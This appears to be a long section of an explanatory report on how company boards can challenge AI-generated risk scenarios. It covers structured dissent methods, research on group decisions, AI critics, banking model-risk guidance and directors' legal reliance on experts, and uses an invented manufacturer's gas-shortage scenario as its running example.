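The finance team at the invented manufacturer could keep varying lost days, prices and hedging without discovering that supermarkets might find another supplier. People who favour organised disagreement think the largest errors in a scenario usually come from assumptions nobody thought to question. They also think open boardroom discussion rarely finds those errors, even when someone at the table knows the missing fact. They recommend structured challenge, which means questioning a result by a set procedure, with assigned roles and a written record.

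### Why open discussion misses things

Suppose three directors of the invented manufacturer each know something that the gas paper leaves out. One used to work for a supermarket and expects it to move its orders elsewhere after a month without deliveries, which would cost £4m in profit. Another has seen ovens crack as they cool and would allow eight more days for repairs, which would cost another £3.2m. The third has heard that a gas supplier is short of money. If the supplier defaulted, the unhedged share would rise from 50% to 80%, which would add £2.7m to the cost.

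Any two of these facts leave the loss below the £25m limit, but all three raise it from £16.5m to £26.4m and break the covenant. Each director could reasonably conclude that the company is safe, and the committee would learn that it isn't only if all three shared what they knew.

Psychologists use the term "hidden profile" for a decision in which the right answer appears only when people pool what they know separately. *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues, 2006) recounts the original experiment by Garold Stasser and William Titus. In that experiment, 83% of groups chose the best option when every member had all the information, compared with 18% when the same information was scattered among the members.

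Schulz-Hardt and colleagues asked 135 three-person groups to choose among four job candidates, one of whom was clearly the best on the full evidence. They varied what the members thought before the groups met.

| Before the discussion | Groups | Chose the best candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone had all the information | 19 | 100% |
| Everyone preferred the same wrong candidate | 28 | 7% |
| Members disagreed and all were wrong | 46 | 26% |
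| Members disagreed and at least one was right | 42 | 62% |

The third row is the most encouraging for boards, because disagreement helped even when nobody started with the right answer. Groups that disagreed talked for 26 minutes on average and mentioned 71% of the available information, compared with 15 minutes and 54% for groups that agreed. The members of one group that agreed from the start mentioned no information at all and finished once they found that they all preferred the same candidate.

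In the groups with scattered information, members mentioned 79% of the facts they all had but 55% of the facts that only one member had. A fact that three people know has three chances of coming up. The board paper is the information that everyone on a risk committee shares, so the discussion will tend to repeat it.

Schulz-Hardt and colleagues told the groups in their experiment two things that no one tells a risk committee: that a correct answer existed and that each member had unique information. The evidence is also mixed. In Stasser and Titus's earlier study, groups split between two wrong options did no better (12% success) than groups that agreed (24%). Schulz-Hardt and colleagues controlled people's starting opinions more directly, so their result probably deserves more weight.

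### Scenarios that directors help to write

The planners who made scenario planning famous at the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell would have expected a scenario to have little effect if it reached directors as a finished paper.

Wack (1985), in *Scenarios*, describes how his team warned Shell's managers in 1972 that an oil shortage was coming. The team also wrote out the comfortable future that most managers took for granted and listed the three miracles it required. Explorers had to find huge reserves in every region at once, oil-producing countries had to pump as much as their customers wanted, and no war or accident could ever create a need for spare capacity. Shell's staff put the chance of finding enough oil at 30% in each region. For three independent regions, the chance of success in all of them would be 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or under 3%.

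The managers liked the presentations, but over the following months no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres acted on them. Wack concluded that people make decisions using a mental picture of the business, and that a good document does not change that picture. Managers have to rebuild it themselves, using material that planners can supply.

Schoemaker and Phadnis (2025), in *How to Make Scenario Planning Stick*, give a harsher account of the same period. They write that Shell ignored its first scenarios because a small group of planners in London had produced them without involving enough senior leaders. Those leaders had more ownership of the later scenarios, which were perhaps less brilliant but had far more influence. Both accounts come from advocates of scenario planning, and neither has a comparison group. The oil embargo of October 1973 also convinced the managers whom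 Wack's team had failed to persuade.

Kees van der Heijden, who taught scenario planning at Strathclyde University, began by interviewing each manager privately. Bradfield (2021), in *Professor Kees van der Heijden*, recalls that these interviews revealed what managers were not thinking about. At a logistics company that specialised in ports, nobody mentioned 3D printing, which could reduce the need to ship goods, even though the world's first 3D-printed building stood less than three miles from the office. 3D printing later played a key part in one of the company's scenarios. Organised disagreement works poorly in a group that is already quarrelling. In Singapore, the interviews revealed so much friction between a chief executive and his team that Bradfield advised against starting scenario planning.

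Van der Heijden thought good scenario projects took months. In *A Faster Way to Build Scenarios That Yield Strategic Insight*, Ramirez, Lang and colleagues (2025) try to keep the participation and use AI to shorten the rest of the process. They start from the "ghost scenario", the future that a company's present strategy implicitly relies on. At Fazer, a Finnish maker of sweets, bread and plant-based drinks, interviews with senior managers identified 15 such assumptions. Twenty people from across the business worked on eight of them for two days, and the team then used language models to analyse the results and draft the stories.

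Fazer had previously asked questions such as what would happen if sales fell sharply, but found that they did not stretch anyone's thinking. In the new exercise, it asked whether its raw materials could change. Managers, who had seen climate change mainly as a reason to cut emissions, now had to consider a future in which the crops they depended on did badly and the countermeasures failed.

At the British insurer Unum, the strategy team wrote opposing claims on cards, for example that AI creates skilled jobs and that it destroys jobs. Groups then worked out a chain of events that would make a set of those claims true by 2040. One participant had recently been a senior executive at a close competitor. Before the exercise, the team itself read sources suggested by a language model, and the model wrote up the scenarios afterwards. Ramirez and colleagues estimate that AI cut the time needed to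 produce the stories and videos by 50% at Fazer and 40% at Unum. Two of the four writers work for those companies, and the article does not measure whether either company made better decisions.

*Co-Creating the Future with AI*, by Persson, Amann and colleagues, describes a Swedish trial in which managers chose the elements of a scenario and ChatGPT wrote the text. Ten managers of a municipal energy and waste company received a list of seven themes, such as energy supply and responsibility for waste, each with two or three possible directions, which allowed 288 combinations. Each of two groups picked one direction per theme, and a facilitator put the choices into a prompt. ChatGPT presented at least one trend as good that some managers had thought was bad, and this started a useful argument.

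Six of the ten managers answered a survey afterwards. They tended to agree that making the scenarios gave them a sense of ownership, but they remembered their own scenarios only slightly better than the others (3.8 against 3.4 out of 5). Half thought their own scenario was the most convincing. With six replies and no comparison group working without AI, the trial shows little more than that the method is workable. Persson and colleagues also concede that the writing process remains opaque, because ChatGPT has taken the expert's place. ChatGPT wrote the scenarios while the managers listened to a presentation.

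The hypothetical committee could apply the useful part of this approach in half an hour by choosing the length of the shortage, the state of the hedges and the supermarkets' reaction before the analyst wrote the prompt. Its members would then know where at least three of the assumptions came from.

### Private estimates before the AI's answer

Once directors have read "30 lost days", most of their own estimates will probably end up somewhere near 30. A committee can avoid this cheaply by asking for estimates first:

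1. The company secretary describes the gas shortage to the directors, the plant manager and the energy manager, leaving out the AI's figures.
2. Each person privately writes down a number of lost days and the main reason for it.
3. The secretary circulates the numbers and reasons without names, next to the AI's 30.
4. At the meeting, the people with the highest and lowest numbers speak first.

If the answers are 12, 20, 35, 45 and 60, the middle one gives a loss of (35 × £0.4m) + £4.5m = £18.5m, fairly close to the paper's figure. The 60 is more interesting because it implies a loss of £28.5m, and the person who wrote it may be the only one who has seen an oven crack.

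In the Delphi method, which RAND developed in the 1950s, people answer anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers, and revise their own over two or more rounds. Anonymity lets a junior manager disagree with the chair without being identified. *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (Rowe and Wright, 1999) reviewed experiments on the method. Delphi groups were more accurate than a plain average of first answers in 12 studies, less accurate in two and equal in two. They were more accurate than ordinary discussion groups in five comparisons, less accurate in one and equal in two.

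The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) adds a discussion between two rounds of private estimates. Each person gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and how confident they are that the truth lies inside the range. Because people choose different levels of confidence, an analyst widens or narrows the ranges to match a common level, such as 80%.

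Suppose the energy manager's best guess is 35 lost days, with a range of 20 to 50 and 60% confidence. Each side of the range is 15 days wide, and stretching it to 80% gives

15 × (80 ÷ 60) = 20 days,

so the new range is 15 to 55. At 50 days the invented manufacturer loses £24.5m and keeps its covenant, but at 55 it loses £26.5m and does not. The manager's modest confidence therefore mattered, although a summary paper would probably have dropped it. The group then discusses the differences, everyone estimates again in private, and the analyst averages the second answers.

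Hemming and colleagues (2018) tested the protocol in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*. Seventy-six people in eight groups made estimates about 14 future events on the Great Barrier Reef, and the researchers later compared the answers with what happened. The pooled estimates were almost always more accurate than individual ones, and discussion improved both. Like members of a risk committee, the participants had varying expertise, but all of their expertise related to the reef. Averaging the estimates of five directors who know nothing about gas will not make up for their lack of knowledge, so the plant and energy managers need to take part.

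### Key assumptions checks and premortems

Estimates help with numbers already in the paper. To find what the paper leaves out, directors can borrow the key assumptions check, a method intelligence agencies use and the CIA describes in *A Tradecraft Primer* (2009). The invented committee first writes its conclusion as one sentence: "A gas shortage would not break our covenant." Members then list everything that must be true for the sentence to hold, whether or not the paper mentions it. They ask why each item must be true and what could make it false. Finally, they keep the items on which the conclusion depends and decide what early sign would show that one was failing.

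The primer gives the example of the hunt for the Washington sniper in 2002. Investigators and the public looked for a white man acting alone in a white van, but the killers were two black men in a blue car. The assumptions had become familiar without anyone setting out to deceive the police. The assumption that "supermarkets will wait" might become familiar at a food company in the same way.

American intelligence agencies have taught methods of this kind for years with little testing. Artner, Girven and Bruce (2016), in RAND's *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, found no systematic evaluation by the agencies. In their own small review, intelligence reports that used structured techniques covered a broader range of outcomes. A committee wants the same from an assumptions check, though a broader range may still omit the outcome that matters.

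In analysis of competing hypotheses, a more formal technique, analysts list the possible explanations and score each piece of evidence against all of them. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, compared analysts trained to use it with colleagues who used no set method. The untrained group was slightly more accurate. Adjusting each analyst's probabilities so that they added up to 100%, and then averaging across analysts, cut the average error by 61%. The result doesn't count against the key assumptions check, which is a different exercise, but it does show that a procedure can look rigorous without improving accuracy.

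In a premortem, the chair announces that something has gone wrong, rather than asking what might. The psychologist Gary Klein popularised the method in a 2007 article, *Performing a Project Premortem*. For the invented committee, the chair might say: "It is next March, and the bank has called in our loan after a gas shortage. Write down why." Everyone writes alone for a few minutes, then they take turns reading out one reason at a time until the list is complete. Management then works on strengthening the plan. Because criticism is part of the task, a director can express doubts about the paper without appearing disloyal.

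The study behind the 30% improvement in foresight that advocates often claim for premortems did not check whether the reasons people gave for events were correct, so the figure can at most describe how many reasons they produced. In that 1989 study, *Back to the future*, Mitchell, Russo and Pennington had people write explanations for events described as certain or uncertain, and as past or future, then counted and classified the reasons. Advocates usually cite Klein's article, which credits the study with showing that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30% better at correctly identifying the reasons for future outcomes.

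The study also found that people explained an event more fully when they treated it as certain, whether it was set in the past or the future. A chair who runs a premortem should therefore say that the covenant has been breached, rather than that it might be.

Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) tested the premortem itself in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of the PreMortem Technique on Plan Confidence*. They asked 178 people to assess a plan for a flu epidemic, using a premortem, one of three other ways of criticising it, or no special method. The premortem reduced people's confidence in the plan the most. Lower confidence is useful if the plan is bad and harmful if it is good, and the experiment could not show which was the case. It therefore does not support telling a board that a premortem will make it 30% better at foreseeing problems. A premortem is still worth ten minutes of a committee's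 time, because it takes little effort and gives quiet directors a turn to speak.

### Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry

Both of these methods assign people to oppose a plan, but they ask for different things.

In devil's advocacy, management presents its recommendation and the assumptions behind it. One or two people then attack both as hard as they can, without having to offer an alternative. Management revises the recommendation and the critics attack it again, until the committee is willing to accept the result. At the invented manufacturer, the advocate would challenge the 30 days, the word "manageable" and the formula that leaves out lost customers.

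Dialectical inquiry requires a second plan. Half the committee argues for leaving the credit line alone, assuming that shortages are brief and supermarkets will wait. The other half assumes the opposite, that a shortage will be long and supermarkets won't wait, and develops the best plan for that case, perhaps a fuel tank and a larger credit line. After the debate, the whole committee decides which assumptions it believes and writes a recommendation that fits them.

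Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan (1986), in *Group approaches for improving strategic decision making*, had groups work on a business case using either one of these methods or ordinary consensus. The groups that argued produced better recommendations and assumptions than the consensus groups, whichever method they used. Dialectical inquiry produced the best assumptions. However, members of the consensus groups were happier with the experience, accepted the decision more readily and were keener to work together again.

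Schweiger and Sandberg (1989) offer an explanation in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision‐making*. They found that groups that argued produced significantly better work than their average member had produced alone, while consensus groups did not.

Later comparisons of the two methods don't agree. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro studied 25 groups and found that devil's advocacy gave better assumptions but took longer. The 1986 result on assumptions was the opposite. Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis of the laboratory studies, *Effects of devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry on decision making*, found that devil's advocacy beat the "expert" approach, in which people receive an expert's recommendation and nobody challenges it. Dialectical inquiry did not reliably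 beat that approach. This comparison is the most relevant one for the invented manufacturer, because an AI-generated scenario that the committee merely notes is much like an unchallenged recommendation.

Fjermestad (2019), in *Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making*, reviewed 52 studies spanning half a century. The experiments favoured devil's advocacy, while the case studies supported dialectical inquiry. The experiments mostly used students, whereas the case studies used managers with a leader in the room. The case studies also lacked comparison groups, which makes their results easier to read favourably. For a committee with an hour, devil's advocacy has the better evidence and needs only one plan. Dialectical inquiry makes more sense when a company is about to spend a lot of money and has time to develop two plans.

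*Uncovering hidden profiles* tested devil's advocacy in groups whose information was scattered among their members, as it is among the three directors who each know one fact. Groups with an advocate made better decisions than groups that discussed freely, but they also had more personal conflict, which could make a decision harder to carry out. According to the study, the benefit may also shrink when the information is more thoroughly hidden. This is a problem because an advocate can attack what is in the board paper but can't make a colleague mention a struggling gas supplier that the advocate has never heard of.

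### Assigned and sincere dissent

People respond differently to someone who sincerely disagrees than to someone who has been asked to disagree. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes how psychologists isolate this effect. Each participant considered a compensation case and read what appeared to be other people's views, which had all been written in advance. In some sessions, one of those people argued for a much higher award. The arguments were word for word the same whether participants were told that this was the person's real opinion or that the experimenter had asked for it.

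Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, compared a sincere dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate, including advocates whose real opinion the group knew. People found more and better solutions with the sincere dissenter than with any of the three. In an earlier experiment, a devil's advocate had mostly led people to think of more support for what they already believed. A committee that hears the other side from a devil's advocate may therefore end the meeting more confident without good reason. In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth adds that you can't really argue with somebody who is pretending, and that even a dissenter who is wrong frees others to speak.

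The finding holds for working adults too. Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002), in *Productive conflict in group decision making*, studied 201 employees and managers in groups of three and observed whether they looked mainly for information that supported the option they preferred. Real differences of opinion reduced this tendency more than a devil's advocate did. Overconfidence seems to be part of the reason, since confidence helped explain the effect of disagreement.

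A chair can't order sincere dissent, but private estimates show who already disagrees. If one director of the invented manufacturer wrote 60 days while everyone else wrote about 30, the chair can ask that director to make the case for 60. When the estimates agree, appointing a devil's advocate is a reasonable fallback, since the experiments still favour an advocate over no challenge. Rotating the role would at least keep the others from learning to ignore one director's objections.

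### AI as the dissenter

Several researchers and software firms have used language models as devil's advocates because the models can keep generating objections without the fatigue or career risk a person might face.

Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) ran an early experiment, *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, with models that are now old. Groups made decisions with advice from one AI system while a language model raised objections. The language model argued against the advice in some groups and against the majority's opinion in others. There were signs that arguing against the advice helped groups accept good advice and reject bad advice. For a risk committee, this suggests aiming the AI critic at the scenario itself, including the figure of 30 days, rather than at what most directors think. Participants preferred a critic that replied to them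 over one that only posted objections.

*Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (Lee and colleagues, 2025) studied 48 people in 12 groups, each with three senior members and one junior. When an AI supplied counterarguments, everyone was more satisfied with the discussion and its outcome, and the juniors gained noticeably. A new director facing three long-serving ones might welcome such help. However, the main results concern how people felt about the discussion, which may not reflect how well the method worked, since people in the 1986 study felt best about the least effective method.

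According to vendors, directors have begun to use AI in this way. Birchall reports that one chief executive has an AI play an activist investor, a shareholder who buys shares in a company to force changes. Brian Stafford, who runs the board-software firm Diligent, says an AI opponent lets boards avoid "awkward" arguments. Pippa Begg, whose firm Board Intelligence also sells AI to boards, imagines a system that interrupts a meeting with an objection. None of these accounts includes evidence about how AI affects boards' decisions. Mark Freebairn of the recruitment firm Odgers worries that boards could develop a new kind of groupthink if they rely on a tool that few directors understand.

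Stafford's selling point may also be a weakness. If sincere dissent works partly because another person holds the view and has to be answered, an AI that argues on request resembles the assigned advocate, and is probably a weaker one because nobody has to face it at the next meeting. An AI that opposes every acquisition also doesn't help directors identify the bad ones.

A narrower use looks more promising. In the sponsored interview *Industrialising the challenge process*, Patrick Naim proposes a system that would search for evidence on one assumption at a time and classify each source it finds as supporting, contradicting or irrelevant. Nedim Baruh of JPMorganChase says that banks now get most of their challenge from model reviewers, typically once every year or two, and that workshop leaders find it hard to contradict experts in person. He hopes the system would be "potentially less biased"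 and raise objections while people are still building the scenario. The interview reports no test of whether it would do either.

One advantage of the idea over a general instruction to disagree is that it produces documents a person can check. If asked to challenge the invented manufacturer's 30-day figure, such a system might return a report of a bakery that took 50 days to reopen. The plant manager could read it and perhaps point out that the bakery had also had a fire.

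### What a second model is likely to miss

A committee might ask one company's model to write the scenario and another's to criticise it. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* reports a correlation of 0.53 between Claude's and Qwen's errors, which gives a rough idea of how much the second model might miss.

Suppose that each of two models overlooks lost customers 30% of the time. If their mistakes were independent, both would overlook them 30% × 30% = 9% of the time. With a correlation r, the chance that both miss is

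p² + r × p × (1 − p),

where p is the chance that either one misses. With p at 0.3 and r at 0.53, the result is 0.09 + 0.11, or about 20%. The second model still helps, since a single model would miss the customers 30% of the time, but the remaining risk is more than double what a director would expect from two independent reviewers. The 0.53 comes from forecasting questions, and nobody knows whether models' omissions in scenarios overlap to the same degree.

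Adding more models brings quickly diminishing returns. If n models' errors are equally large and every pair has correlation r, averaging their estimates of lost days is worth

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent estimates. With r at 0.53, two models are worth 1.3 and four are worth 1.5. The total never reaches two, however many subscriptions the company buys.

The experiments on hidden profiles suggest that giving an AI critic different information would make it more useful than giving it a different personality. Two models that read the same two-page paper are like directors who discuss only what they all know. The invented manufacturer could give the critic the oven repair records, the gas supplier's latest accounts and the supermarket contracts, none of which the first model saw. The contracts may specify how long a customer must wait before buying elsewhere, and a language model can find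 that clause in seconds.

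## The view that specialists should do the challenging

A well-run argument can bring out what a committee's members know, but it can't reveal faults that none of them are able to spot. For instance, only someone able to rebuild Soleimani's calculation could have noticed how much the benchmark affected the result. People who hold the fourth view conclude that criticising a model is skilled work, and that non-technical directors should no more attempt it than they should audit the accounts themselves. They think the board's task is to make sure that competent, independent people have examined the model and that management has acted on their findings.

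This view comes from banking, where supervisors have spent years explaining how to criticize a model well. In April 2026, American supervisors rewrote their guidance and left out the kind of AI that writes scenarios.

### Builders, checkers and auditors

Large financial firms usually divide the work among three groups, known as the three lines. The business builds and uses a model, an independent risk function tests it, and internal audit checks the quality of the testing. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other bank supervisors and known as SR 26-2, keeps this division. Under the guidance, auditors should judge whether the bank's practices are rigorous and whether staff follow them, but generally shouldn't repeat the testers' work.

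*Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), known as SR 11-7, was issued by the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises America's national banks. It explains that the people who use a model make poor critics of it because they concentrate on whatever affects their own results or pay and seldom dispute an answer that suits them. At the invented manufacturer, a treasurer who would have to arrange any larger credit line has no reason to dispute a loss of £16.5m, but would probably check a loss of £30m line by line.

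The invented manufacturer has muddled these roles. An analyst in the risk team wrote the prompt, and a risk manager wrote the summary.

| Job | Who does it at a large bank | Who did it for the gas paper |
|---|---|---|
| Write the scenario and calculate the loss | The business | The risk team and the finance team |
| Test the result | An independent risk function | Nobody |
| Check that the testing works | Internal audit | Nobody |

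The department that should have tested the scenario produced it, so its approval provides little independent assurance. Language models make this overlap of roles more likely because a risk analyst can now produce a scenario without a project team.

### What effective challenge requires

In 2011 the Federal Reserve and OCC defined "effective challenge" as "critical analysis by objective, informed parties" who can identify a model's limits and assumptions and bring about changes. They said it depended on incentives, competence and influence. In SR 26-2 the critics are "objective experts" who need enough expertise to criticise the model, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the organisation to get it changed.

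The change of wording matters to directors because somebody who has run factories for thirty years could pass as an informed party on lost production days, but hardly as an expert on models. The new definition also drops incentives. Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the two texts, notes that the 2011 version suggested linking testers' pay to the quality of their criticism. Without such an incentive, a reviewer can look independent on the organisation chart and still earn a bonus that depends on the project going ahead.

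A critic needs expertise, independence and standing. An outside statistician without standing is ignored, while a finance director has standing but may have built the spreadsheet. Suppose the invented manufacturer asks an engineer from another of its sites to review the estimate of 30 lost days. She knows ovens and has no stake in the answer, but the risk manager can ignore her unless the committee's chair has announced that the paper won't go forward without her agreement. A non-technical board can't supply expertise, but it can give a critic standing, which hardly anyone else in the company can do.

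### Validating a gas shortage

The supervisors call model testing "validation", and SR 26-2 divides it into three parts. All three can be applied to the gas paper, though some work better than others.

The tester examines the model's **conceptual soundness**, meaning its design, assumptions and data. A specialist would quickly see that the invented manufacturer's formula leaves out lost customers and the drop in gas use when a plant is idle. When a model's theory is hard to examine, the Federal Reserve accepts other assessments, such as comparing it with other models.

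**Outcomes analysis.** The tester compares the model's output with what happened. A bank can do this for loans, because every year some borrowers default and the rest don't. The gas shortage hasn't happened, but part of the formula can still face the facts. Suppose a burst boiler stopped the plant for six days last year. At £0.4m a day, the formula puts the cost at £2.4m. If the accounts show £3.0m, each lost day really cost £0.5m, and the scenario's loss becomes

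(30 × £0.5m) + £4.5m = £19.5m,

which cuts the headroom from £8.5m to £5.5m. The boiler can't confirm the 30 days, however.

In ongoing monitoring, the tester keeps checking that the model still works as products, customers and markets change. With a rented language model, this means testing again whenever the supplier updates it.

Scenarios will often provide too little data for a proper test. For such cases, *SR 11-7 Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), the covering letter the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco sent to local banks, advised paying more attention to the model's limitations and making sure senior managers know about them. That advice is sensible for the gas paper too, though it leaves the specialist with less to offer than in lending.

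### The model that the guidance leaves out

A footnote in SR 26-2 excludes generative AI, which produces new text or images, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks in several steps, because both are "novel and rapidly evolving". Traditional statistical models and other kinds of AI stay in scope. The definition of a model has also narrowed to exclude simple arithmetic of the kind found in spreadsheets.

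For a large American bank, this splits a scenario paper down the middle.

| Part of the paper | Does SR 26-2 cover it? |
|---|---|
| Language model that writes the story and chooses the severity | No |
| Statistical generator that simulates interest rates | Yes |
| Statistical model that turns the shocks into loan losses | Yes |
| One-line spreadsheet formula like the invented manufacturer's | Probably not |

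The bank's testers could pass the loan-loss model without anyone examining the prompt used to generate the recession scenario they ran through it. The 2011 definition would probably have covered the one-line formula too, because it included calculations based on people's judgement as long as the output was a number.

Whoever tests the loss model can still ask where the 30 days came from, because the quality of a model's inputs is one of the things that make it risky under SR 26-2. Under the footnote, banks also decide on suitable controls for whatever the guidance doesn't cover. The consultancy CRA warns in *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) that the exclusion is "not a free pass".

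Even where the guidance applies, it sets no enforceable standards, and "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". Supervisors can still act if poor control of models leads a bank to break the law or behave in an unsafe or unsound way. The agencies expect the guidance to matter mainly to banks with more than $30bn of assets. The 2011 version was also formally non-binding, but Sullivan & Cromwell point out that it tied several provisions to "supervisory expectations", which left banks unsure what would happen if they ignored it. According to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee has cited risks from AI in asking regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder to criticise banks.

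In April, OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) said the agencies would "in the near future" ask the public for information about banks' use of AI, including generative AI. In July, CRA still described the request as planned, and the agencies do not appear to have issued it by early December.

OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) announced a framework on 4 November for its examiners to evaluate banks' use of "super intelligence", the term an executive order introduced for AI. The framework applies mostly to the generative and agentic systems that SR 26-2 omits (OCC, 2026). It describes sixteen areas an examiner might look at, including testing, internal audit and independent challenge. A law firm's summary, Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), stresses that the framework creates no new expectations for banks.

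Any risk committee would benefit from the OCC framework's suggestion to classify an AI system by what would happen if it failed, not by how sophisticated it is. A simple program that can make payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff draft documents. An AI tool that writes risk scenarios may produce only two pages of text, but if the committee uses a number in those pages to set its credit line, a bad number will have the same consequences as a bad credit line. A company that classifies the tool as a drafting assistant will probably never test it.

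Examiners have begun asking banks about AI before the formal guidance has caught up. PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026) cites a Reuters report from June that regulators had begun asking about AI during routine examinations. Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026) reports that in September the umbrella group for state supervisors, who oversee about 79% of American banks, published questions and risk tiers for examiners to use.

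### What supervisors expect boards to understand

US regulators once clearly backed the view that a board should make sure specialists did their work. SR 11-7 called for the board or its delegates to approve the bank's policies on models and review them every year, and for internal audit's findings on models to reach the board. The covering letter added that board members should ensure that the level of model risk was "within their tolerance".

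SR 26-2 has none of this. According to Sullivan & Cromwell, in its place is a general remark that managing models benefits from clear roles and well-defined accountability. SR 26-2 also drops the requirement to review every model at least once a year. Directors of American banks still have their ordinary legal duties, but the guidance on models no longer explains what those duties involve.

Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority expects more of directors. Its principles, SS1/23, took effect in May 2024 for banks that use their own models to calculate regulatory capital. The regulator expects the board to approve the policy on models, set a limit on model risk and give a named senior manager responsibility for the whole system. It also expects directors themselves to challenge the outputs of the most important models, which means understanding what those models can and can't do, the conditions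 in which they work, and what would happen if they performed badly. The British definition of a model covers outputs that aren't numbers, so a language model's story about a damaged pipeline could count.

Canada's final guideline, E-23, dates from September 2025, takes effect in May 2027 and covers insurers as well as banks. CRA read its definition of a model as including essentially any algorithm that turns data into an output, including opaque AI. The guideline aims to have the whole institution understand model risk, and it focuses less on what directors in particular should know than the British principles do.

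The Monetary Authority of Singapore, by contrast, has written guidance specifically about AI. Its guidelines, proposed in November 2025, would cover generative AI and AI agents at all financial institutions. Boards and senior managers would be responsible for setting up the framework for managing AI risk and for encouraging the right attitude to that risk.

| Guidance | Would it cover a language model that writes scenarios? | What it asks of directors |
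|---|---|---|
| US, SR 11-7 (2011, withdrawn) | Unclear, as it predates them | Approve policy yearly, receive audit findings |
| US, SR 26-2 (2026) | No | Nothing specific |
| UK, SS1/23 (2023) | Probably | Understand and challenge the most important models |
| Canada, E-23 (from 2027) | Yes | Little specific to directors |
| Singapore (2025 proposal) | Yes | Oversee AI risk and set up a framework |

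British directors have specialists but must still do some of the challenging themselves, so the British approach doesn't fully fit the view that specialists should do it. The regulator seems to think that a board that doesn't understand a model's limits can't tell whether the specialists have done their job. That is also the hardest objection to answer if everything is left to specialists.

### Doubts about human review

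Companies that use AI often promise to keep a "human in the loop", a person who reviews and approves each output before anyone acts on it. Morrison Foerster distinguishes this from a human "on the loop", who watches the system and can step in. A sentence such as "a member of the risk team reviewed this scenario" reassures many committees.

In May 2026, executives of the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, questioned human-in-the-loop review as a way of governing AI. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reports that they suggested keeping overall accountability matters more. Experiments on how well people review AI give some grounds for their doubt.

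The OCC's own framework illustrates the problem. According to a footnote, staff prepared it with AI, and its content "has been reviewed, edited, and approved by a human". The disclosure is commendable, but it doesn't show how much the human changed.

Accountability is at least easier to check. The American Banker opinion piece *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* asks whether a bank could name the individual, rather than the committee or department, who answers for each AI agent in its critical processes. The committee at the invented manufacturer could ask who answers for the 30-day figure. If three people each thought it was one of the others, the committee would learn that nobody had taken responsibility for it. But the figure can still be wrong when a named person is accountable, and punishing that person afterwards won't undo a breach of the loan covenant.

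### Relying on experts under company law

Outside banking, most companies have no supervisor to tell them how to test a model. Their directors have general legal duties, and courts have had to decide how far directors can meet those duties by relying on other people.

Delaware, where more than half of large American companies are incorporated, comes close to writing the fourth view into law. Section 141(e) of its corporation law protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from the company's officers, employees or board committees. The same protection covers reports from "any other person" the company chose with reasonable care, if the directors reasonably believe that the matter is within that person's professional or expert competence.

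An AI tool has no obvious place in that list, because it is neither an officer nor an employee, and on an ordinary reading it isn't a person. A director who asks a chatbot about gas shortages the night before a meeting is probably not protected by relying on its answer. But if the director relies on the risk manager's paper, they are relying on an employee, even if a language model wrote most of it. It is unsettled whether the courts would agree if the employee had only signed the paper.

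The protection also has a limit that is relevant to the gas paper. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the directors of Trans Union had approved the sale of their company for $55 a share after a two-hour meeting and a 20-minute talk by the chief executive. They hadn't asked how he arrived at the price, and he hadn't read the agreement. The Delaware Supreme Court ruled that the law protects "good faith, not blind, reliance" and that his talk didn't qualify as a report. A risk manager who presents 30 lost days without knowing where the figure came from is in a similar position. Delaware changed its law in 1986, and companies can now exempt directors from paying damages for mere carelessness, so directors' own money is rarely at risk.

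Australian directors may also rely on experts, but the Corporations Act requires them to assess independently what they receive. The Federal Court applied a strict standard in *ASIC v Healey* (2011). Centro, a shopping-centre group, had shown about A$1.5bn of debt as long-term in its 2007 accounts when it was due within a year, and had left out guarantees worth US$1.75bn. Management and the outside auditors, PwC, both missed the errors. Justice Middleton found that the directors had breached their duties because they knew about the debts and should have noticed the errors by reading the accounts carefully.

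The directors had to read the accounts for themselves, compare them with what they already knew about the business and ask about anything that didn't fit, though the judge didn't expect them to be accountants. They complained about the volume of paper, but he replied that a board can control the information it receives.

Directors have a legal duty to approve the accounts but not a gas scenario, so Centro applies to scenarios mainly by analogy, though the analogy is useful. The directors of the invented manufacturer know that the bank can act if profit falls below £15m. They should notice, without a specialist's help, that a paper describing a £16.5m loss as "manageable" is incomplete if it doesn't mention the covenant.

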